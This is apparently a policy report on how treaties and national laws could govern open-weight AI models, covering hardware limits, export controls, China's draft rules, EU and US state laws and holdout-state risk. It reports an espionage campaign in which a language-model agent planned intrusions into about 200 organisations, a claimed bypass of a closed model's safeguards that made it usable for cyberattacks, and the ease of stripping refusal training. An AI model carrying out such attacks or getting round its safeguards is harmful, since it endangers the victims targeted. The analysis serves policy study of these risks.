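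The MIRI draft would cover some of these machines. Eighteen H100s are over its limit of 16, and so is a full server of eight B300s. But the draft counts only computing speed, and running a model depends at least as much on memory. Six B300s would hold Kimi K3 with a little memory to spare, yet they count as only about 14 H100-equivalents, so their owner would not have to declare them. Slower machines are even further below the limit. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, and four of these could hold the model. They would be far too slow to serve a company's customers, but one person asking for advice could tolerate the wait. If a treaty is meant to cover the use of large models, its limit should include memory as well as speed.

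Smaller models need no special equipment to run. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at half a byte each takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, so a rule on hardware would affect only some of the popular models.

The protection from hardware costs also weakens as small models improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one high-end gaming card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the true gap was probably longer, because developers often tune small models to public tests. Even so, the need for expensive hardware may delay widespread private use of a given ability by only a year or so.

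Someone who can't afford the hardware can rent chips or pay a host per token. The United States already requires some checks on cloud customers, and a host that runs the model can also see the requests. Hardware needs are therefore most useful for steering small groups towards companies that can watch for misuse and cut off their access.

### Businesses that use published models

A government can control a closed model far more tightly than an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins with this episode. A similar order to Moonshot could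 shut down its own service, but every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 would keep working.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates are chips, cloud services and hosting, because companies still supply all three. Requiring a licence for the weights themselves has little effect once they are public, and requiring one before publication would prevent an open release. Just Security, an online journal on law and policy, objects that such controls would force developers to identify every user and would still do little about misuse at home.

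US sanctions on the developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, have not kept its models from spreading. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to it. The list doesn't forbid Americans to use what a listed company publishes. Eighteen months later, Nvidia had compressed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face was using the model to investigate the attack on its systems. Stronger financial sanctions could ban payments to a developer, but a free download involves no payment.

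Rules can also apply directly to the businesses that use a model. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* describes reports that American officials were considering security warnings to discourage regulated companies from using Chinese models. Govrin runs an AI company and the account is second-hand, but the method is plausible because a bank that ignored such a warning would struggle to justify its decision after a breach.

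Procurement rules go further. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred DeepSeek from government devices. Those bans affect officials, but such rules can also reach private firms. Since 2020 American federal agencies have generally been unable to contract with companies that use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, as an important part of their own systems. A treaty could require its members to apply the same condition to models that fail a safety test. Most large companies sell something to a government, so many would stop using such a model altogether.

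Liability gives businesses a financial reason to be careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its product can be liable for defects in it. A company that sold a medical device based on a faulty open-weight model could therefore be liable, even if the model's developer was in another country or had disappeared.

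The EU's AI Act is less helpful for small modifications. Under guidance from July 2025, a company that changes a general-purpose model takes on the duties of its developer only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, that would be

(3.5 × 10²⁴) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 130,000 times as much as the ten-person group used in its fine-tuning job. The threshold spares honest start-ups a great deal of paperwork, but a harmful modification can be just as small.

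Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, and urges policymakers to focus instead on the firms that provide access to models. This fits the evidence about ordinary businesses, which have customers and assets to lose, but contracts and lawsuits are less likely to deter attackers.

### An attack run on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike described a group of attackers beyond the reach of such rules. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the espionage group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China, used the ARTEX program with DeepSeek and another commercial language model to attack several high-value targets.

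The campaign began on 17 October. In 11 days, one ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers broke into nine of the organisations and continued to operate inside them. A human chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. The model planned the attack, issued commands and tried another route when one failed.

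The campaign is better evidence of speed than of new skills. The techniques were familiar. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the model authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and those keys had probably not been changed since. But automation lets a few people do much more. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that such tools will help "small teams" attack many targets at once. CrowdStrike thinks one person probably ran a separate ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions.

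Using the model cost very little. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At AISI's estimated price for DeepSeek V4-Pro, that would cost about $17. Kimi K3 would cost more. A model does roughly two operations for each active parameter and token, and Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters:

2 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (1.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations

At 40% utilisation, 18 H100s would take about 11 hours and cost about $400 to rent. Software that reuses its work on repeated text would considerably reduce both the time and the cost.

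In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack that used Kimi K3, and it believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Moonshot had published the weights only weeks earlier, so the absence of recorded attacks meant little. A cost of a few hundred dollars per target would hardly deter a group that expected a valuable result. It might matter more to someone attacking 200 targets, since the same amount of work on each would cost about $80,000 in total with Kimi K3 and $3,300 with DeepSeek. TeamT5 also thought that hackers chose DeepSeek because of its weak safeguards.

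Help Net Security doesn't say whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for the company's service. If the group used the service, DeepSeek had records of the requests and could have closed the account, and a treaty could require it to do so. If the group ran a downloaded copy, no company could see what it was doing. In either case the attackers could switch models, since ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many others, according to its documentation.

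NDTV also describes a real group of about ten people, a Chinese start-up that sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). At least four hacking groups bought it. During an attack on a Western think tank, the company asked ChatGPT for help decrypting a stolen database of messages. Investigators found out because someone had left thousands of screenshots on a public drive. The company used a closed model, so OpenAI could have cut it off, but only if OpenAI had recognised the work as an attack. One customer's activity overlaps with that of a group the US Justice Department links to the Chinese government, so Chinese police may have had little wish to intervene.

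### How far each control reaches

The table applies each control to the three developers. The time limits are rough, and some depend on how quickly competitors publish similar models.

| Control | Closed-model firm | Open-weight laboratory | Ten-person group | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Useful, because the firm keeps the weights | Protects only unaltered copies | Affects only members who don't try to remove it | Hours, once someone decides to remove it |
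| Filtered training data | Useful as a second safeguard | Can do it only before release | Slows it in biology, probably less in cyber | Months, until someone publishes an equally capable unfiltered model |
| Removal from platforms | Irrelevant unless the weights leak | Loses its main route to new users | Stops a start-up, but hardly a gang | A day or two for determined users, much longer for casual ones |
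| Hardware needs | Has its own chips or rents them | Has its own chips or rents them | Pushes it towards smaller models, rented chips or a host | About a year, until a small model catches up |
| Procurement, liability and sanctions | Reach it fully | Cost it business customers, but don't stop downloads | Reach a start-up, but not a gang | As long as governments enforce them |

Only two of these controls seriously constrain a gang that has downloaded a model, and both work better if the treaty requires them early. The developer has to filter the data before training the model, and hosts and cloud companies need rules on suspicious customers before the gang opens an account. A government that waits until after a dangerous release can still keep the model out of most businesses, but it will have to rely on its police and network defenders to deal with the gang.

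## Whether governments will restrain their own developers

An AI treaty would depend on governments enforcing it against their own companies, including those they want to succeed. In 2026 the United States temporarily cut off access to two American models, and China drafted export controls on Chinese ones. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that are milder but more permanent.

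### How Washington switched off two models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most capable models. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

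Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. The department had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The regulation was an odd choice, because the order applied to foreigners from every country and named no military-intelligence use.

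It is also doubtful that giving a foreigner access to a model over the internet counts as an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's customers saw only its answers, not its weights. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release. Its earlier advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion, and also weakens the November rule on rented chips. The government could argue that access amounts to release because customers can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The rules on release inside the country exclude object code, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it.

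In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. However, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the department had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by 1 July. The courts may therefore never decide whether the order was lawful. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

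The episode shows that a government can stop a large closed-model firm in an evening, without a new statute. It is weaker evidence that a government would do so to honour a treaty. The department acted alone, on disputed facts, against a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and it backed down in less than three weeks.

The shutdown also made American models look less dependable to foreign customers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone in any country could download it. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as a response to the order. The order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising, because a laboratory can't build a model overnight. But a foreign business that had just lost access to Fable had good reason to consider GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the laboratories'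 engineers, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since the order exempted citizens and permanent residents.

A treaty could avoid some of this damage by stating in advance when a government may switch a model off and who checks the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar a few days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

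### A lighter hand with open weights

Washington has been far more cautious about restricting open-weight models. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for a government review of cyber risks before release. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that White House officials told the leading American developers on 4 August that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. It describes the exemption as covering open-weight models in general. Compulsory tests might have followed, but Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours.

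The exemption changes little for Chinese models, because the United States could not have made Moonshot submit its models for testing, and American testers can download them once they are public. The exemption matters more for American companies that publish weights. If it also covers them, the programme leaves out the releases that most need testing beforehand.

In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and stop buying them. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported the order, citing an Energy Department notice of 27 October that listed data security and supply-chain risks among the reasons. Private companies were unaffected. Microsoft had put DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud service, and in the same month Amazon made Z.ai's GLM-5.3 generally available on Amazon's cloud service. The government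 was protecting its own computers from a foreign supplier, which is much easier politically than restraining a domestic one. None of these American measures would have delayed the publication of any weights.

### What China's draft would cover

China already reviews AI services before they reach the public. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had passed a security assessment and completed the required filing, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That system governs services, however, and Chinese laboratories have freely published weights while it has been in force.

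On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies. Six of these would be prohibited from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The entry that matters most for open-weight models restricts the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code and architecture. It would apply to any model that meets one of three tests:

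- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten.

The computing test uses the same figure as the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest Chinese training runs were at about a fifth of it, according to ChinaTalk (2026), which cites Epoch AI. The six-times rule shows how far away it is. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on

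10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or 160 trillion, about nine times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

The parameter test fits Chinese models much better. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they favour designs that store many parameters but use only a small share of them for each token. Such models need little computing for their size. A developer could avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but that would get harder to justify as models grow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

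The ranking test is the vaguest. A model can qualify through its overall performance, specialised skills, number of calls from users, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. The test uses the model's position at the time of export, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A model that nobody outside the company has used may have no ranking when its weights are released, so the test would work best for models the company has already offered as a service.

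The table applies the tests to well-known Chinese models. The ranking column is an estimate.

| Model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Probably | Public before the draft |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Almost certainly not | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Probably | Public since 4 November |
| Qwen3.8, largest version | No | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Possibly | Public before the draft |
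| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | No | Yes | Unclear | Closed |
| Qwen4-Max | Almost certainly not | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Probably | Closed |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No | Possibly | Public before the draft |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | No | No | Probably, for number of calls | Public before the draft |

Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the ranking test does not need to be amended as training gets cheaper. But it stops covering a model once ten better ones exist, even if the model is as useful to an attacker as before. A treaty that copied the test would therefore deal better with dangers that depend on how a model compares with others than with dangers that depend only on what the model can do.

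Other entries depend on what a technology does. The draft would prohibit the export of AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence to export AI that helps find security flaws and meets certain benchmarks. The commerce ministry gave the risk of non-state actors obtaining such tools as one of its reasons, in a question-and-answer statement carried by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Beijing therefore shares some of the worries that lead others to propose a treaty.

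### An open door with a register beside it

The draft would still leave most open-weight releases possible. The controls would not cover AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so nobody would have to withdraw Kimi K3. The first publication of a restricted model would need a licence, but the ministry promises to make licences for open-source exports automatic, so in most cases a company could export as soon as it filed. A company would not need a licence to sell access to a restricted model through an app or online service. It would need one to install the model on computers abroad, but could qualify for automatic approval if it used its own overseas cloud.

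Officials usually grant an automatic licence to everyone who applies correctly, which would make it a way of keeping records. However, the analyst Alex Colville, quoted in Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, said it was unclear how immediate clearance would work. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on these promises before the final rules appear. The easier procedure is also available only for restricted technologies. A company whose model met the description of a prohibited technology would apparently have no lawful way to publish it for the first time.

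Part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology in the draft, even if the export had already begun. The duty covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that required registration while the changes were still a draft.

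The rule on foreign owners follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it, but Chinese authorities reviewed the sale and had it reversed. China was evidently willing to overrule a company that had left the country, at least to keep valuable technology from an American buyer.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was an early case for the new duty. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October, a week after registration began, and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. At the time of the announcement, Inc. Russia wrote that nobody knew whether the new regime would apply to those weights. The regime's wording suggests that it did, since the model has more than 2 trillion parameters and Moonshot's licence permits people abroad to use it. The registration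 form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

Registration does not need the ministry's consent, so it would not have stopped Moonshot. But through registration the ministry could learn that a powerful model was about to become public while there was still time to object. Members of a treaty that required tests before release would need that information, and China could now get it through the legal duty to register.

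The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted the draft since. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, dated 3 December, still describes it as a proposal. Registration continues until the final list takes effect. Anything already public by then would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models soon.

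### Why Chinese developers changed their releases

Several Chinese companies became more careful in the autumn of 2026. The draft is only one possible reason, because they had earlier warnings. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Ding and Anderson reported that in early November an official at China's economic planning agency also promised faster work on safety standards for AI developers.

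Moonshot said it had removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. In its own tests, which nobody has independently checked, the model solved 81% of a set of hard problems in finding and exploiting software flaws. A version without the restrictions solved 90.5%, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills, reduced cyber risks* (2026). The restricted model failed twice as often, but an attacker would still have a model that solves about four in five such problems.

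The announcement came a week after the draft. Moonshot could hardly have changed the training data, trained the model and compared it with an unrestricted version in that time, so it must have decided earlier. It may have been reacting to the July meetings, to the dangers themselves or to both. It also had commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, since it was preparing for a possible Hong Kong stock-market listing in early 2027.

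Moonshot also stood to make money from publishing. Its licence lets people use, alter and share the model for free, but a company that sells access to it and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If the draft had made publication slow or uncertain, Moonshot would have lost a way to attract paying customers, but it published on the promised date.

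Alibaba, by contrast, launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed, though it promised smaller open-weight versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The timing makes regulation look like the cause. With 2.4 trillion parameters, Qwen4-Max would meet the size test, but keeping the weights in China while selling access would avoid the need for a licence.

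But Alibaba had kept its best model closed in the spring, months before the draft. Transpacifica attributes that decision to business reasons, noting that DeepSeek and Moonshot went on publishing their best models. Alibaba then published Qwen3.8 in full, so its policy was changing even without a new rule. It sells Qwen4-Max through its own cloud services, and free weights would let other cloud companies compete for the same customers. Alibaba therefore has both commercial and regulatory reasons to keep the model closed, and outsiders can't yet tell how much each matters. If it started publishing its largest models again once automatic licences were available, that would suggest regulation had been holding it back.

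Alibaba also filtered material on cyberattacks out of Qwen4-Max's training data and added new safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* (2026). A wish to sell more cloud computing doesn't explain the filtering very well. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said his company reduced such abilities in Hy4 because models would soon be able to do real harm in cyber and later in biology. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for security checks in August, two months before the draft.

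The evidence suggests that Chinese companies respond to signals from their government before any law is in force, which would help a treaty that Beijing supported. But there is no public sign that Beijing has ever blocked the release of a model's weights for safety reasons.

### What European and American state laws leave out

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test how the model stands up to attack and report serious incidents. Kimi K2.5 is below this level on Epoch AI's estimate. Kimi K3 would pass it after

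10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

or 16 trillion. Alibaba had already used 18 trillion for a much smaller model in 2024, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold.

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, so a laboratory can't escape the safety duties by publishing its weights. Under guidance the Commission issued in July 2025, it also doesn't cover models whose licence makes some users negotiate separate commercial terms. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.2 would probably qualify, but Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro probably would not.

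The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On paper, this power is stronger than anything in the American state laws, but it is of little use once the weights are public.

Most people who modify models are exempt, because few modifications reach the threshold of a third of the original training compute. Even if another company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, one of the most talked-about models of 2025, its work would have fallen far below that threshold.

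California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets higher thresholds and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish information about each new model of this size and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Under the law, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation but cannot block a release.

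New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it uses the same limits for computing and revenue, and it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. In May 2026, Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, which also requires developers to report incidents, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

The thresholds in California and New York are high enough to exclude even some well-known models. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, training GPT-5 took about two-thirds of the 10²⁶ FLOP needed to reach the compute threshold. Moonshot's revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year by August 2026, so it may soon exceed the revenue threshold, but its models are still far below the compute threshold.

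The next table shows how each rule would treat the three developers. In it, the closed-model firm is American and the open-weight laboratory is Chinese.

| Rule | Closed-model firm | Open-weight laboratory | Ten-person group |
|---|---|---|---|
| American "is informed" letter | Covered, and officials can act within hours | Outside, because it is Chinese and its models are public | Outside in practice, because officials have to know whom to write to |
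| American voluntary tests | Covered if it takes part | Outside | Outside |
| American order on DeepSeek | Outside | Only DeepSeek, which loses government customers | Outside, unless it sells DeepSeek products to the government |
| Chinese registration and proposed licences | Outside; a Chinese firm would also be outside if it only sold online access | Covered for new models that meet a test | Outside if it works abroad; in China, depends on the model |
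| EU AI Act | Covered, with full duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered, with full duties above 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer below it if the licence qualifies | Outside, unless its change uses over a third of the original compute |
| California and New York | Covered above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Outside at present, because its models took too little computing | Outside |

The Chinese draft may treat small groups more strictly than the others do, because fine-tuning a model doesn't change how many parameters it has. If ten people in Shanghai spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Kimi K3, the result would still have 2.8 trillion parameters, and the draft, read literally, would require them to register before publishing it. The ministry might instead treat the model as technology that was already public. A group that altered a 30-billion-parameter model would not meet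 the size test, but the entries on cyberattacks might still apply.

Elsewhere, lawmakers deliberately exempted small groups to spare start-ups and university teams the paperwork. A treaty based on these laws would have the same gap unless its members added an offence defined by purpose, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most countries already punish people who break into computer networks, whatever tools they use. But hardly any of these rules would require a small group to tell anyone that it is fine-tuning a model for an attack or preparing to publish one.

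## Whether one state outside the agreement can undo it

How much harm a holdout state can do depends on what the treaty controls. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to cut production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. A country outside the treaty that made 2% of the world's supply could do about 2% of the damage. But if a laboratory anywhere publishes a dangerous open-weight model, people in every other country can download it the same day. Each country's protection therefore depends on the least restrictive state that has a capable developer.

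Closed models from a state outside the agreement would be easier to contain than open-weight ones. Members could block the service or forbid their companies to pay for it, and the developer would need computing power to serve each new user.

### How the risk grows with the number of states

Suppose ten states each have a developer able to build a certain dangerous model, and each state has a 5% chance of permitting its release in any given year. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one permits it is

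1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40% a year. Over five years it would be 92%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the risk grows in the same way from any small starting figure.

| Capable states | Yearly risk if each has a 5% chance | Yearly risk if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

For models near the frontier, the number of capable states is probably closer to three than to ten, since most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, the United States and France. That number will rise as training gets cheaper.

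Now suppose that nine of the ten states join a treaty and enforce it well enough to cut their own chances to 0.5%, while the tenth stays outside at 5%:

1 − (0.95 × 0.995⁹) ≈ 0.09

The treaty has reduced the yearly risk from 40% to 9%, so the holdout hasn't undone it. But the treaty may also lead developers to move to the holdout to escape the rules. If that raises the holdout's own yearly risk to 30%, the total risk goes back up to 33%, and the treaty loses most of its benefit.

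States don't decide independently. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each state has a 1% chance of permitting the release, but that in the tenth year, perhaps after a quarrel between the great powers, each has a 41% chance. Every state's average is still 5%, but the average yearly risk of at least one release falls from 40% to 19%, because the releases are concentrated in the bad years. If all ten states always made the same decision, the risk would be only 5%. The risk can also rise, because a state might be more willing to permit a release when no other state has, since its developer would then get all the attention and customers. At the extreme, if no two states ever permitted a release in the same year, the risk would be 50%.

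A state can permit a harmful release without being reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group whose members all want the best for everyone, and any of whom can act alone. Each member slightly misjudges the action's value. If the most optimistic member favours the action, it goes ahead, even if all the others rightly think it harmful. A larger group is likely to contain a more extreme optimist. Ten governments that honestly tested the same model would face this problem unless they agreed to accept a joint decision.

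### Why a state might stay outside

Most countries have no frontier laboratory and rely on models from abroad. A government that remembers the shutdown of Fable 5 may see a treaty against open weights as a promise to remain dependent on American or Chinese companies. Some countries already pay for alternatives. The United Arab Emirates has published its Falcon models since 2023, and Swiss public universities published Apertus in 2025. Neither country's models have been close to the frontier, but both countries would have something to lose from such a treaty.

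A holdout also keeps most of the benefits of a release and bears little of the harm. The jobs, investment and prestige go to the country where the developer is based. If that country is small, nearly all the victims of misuse will live elsewhere.

Developers can move to a country outside the agreement. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, left China in 2017 when the government banned such exchanges. It went to Japan, announced a move to Malta in 2018, and then for years would not name a headquarters. American prosecutors still reached it through its American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. An AI developer that gives its model away may have no customers through whom a foreign prosecutor could reach it.

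Moving a whole laboratory is hard because it needs thousands of chips and a specialised staff, but a company could easily move only the release. It could train a model in a member state, send the weights to a subsidiary in a holdout state and publish them there. A treaty could close this route by applying its rules to a company's foreign subsidiaries and to nationals abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for individuals. China's reversal of the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore suggests that a determined government can enforce such a rule. In November 2026 President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He presented this as economic policy, but such penalties would also make relocation harder.

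### What governments agreed in 2026

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The United States is not a member. Twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African, and the rest include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) also names Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan.

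*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, so it can bind members to the organisation's rules. But the aims in the Shanghai government's announcement, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), are general, such as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". They don't limit developers or mention publishing weights or misuse by non-state actors. The membership may matter more than the aims. Russia and Pakistan might refuse to join an agreement led by Washington, but China now has a forum for proposing common rules to them.

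A week later, digital ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Chengdu. APEC's 21 members include the United States, China and Taiwan, which is useful for AI because few international bodies admit Taiwan. The ministers' statement, published by APEC (2026), encourages but doesn't require members to support open-source models that have "strong security assurance through development and deployment". This could be read as a condition on release, but the ministers didn't define it or say who should check it. The statement also acknowledges the "deliberate misuse of AI" without saying who might misuse it. The next day, APEC's forum on AI repeated the sentence about open source but left out misuse.

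When President Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The commitments are political, with no penalty for breaking them, and neither announcement mentions AI releases or non-state actors. However, Arab48 (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had listed cyberattacks by non-state actors among the risks officials discussed before the summit. It added that the White House had not said which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incident would trigger its use.

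Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Such a system would suit closed models, but if a gang uses a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI company sees the incident, so a government would have to learn of it from the victims.

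### What the November meetings produced

In early November Bessent said the dialogue had been established and that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models "before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His remark is the clearest reference to release in any of these arrangements, although exchanging practices would not oblige either country to use them.

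When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ noted that he didn't say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent gave the most specific result, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

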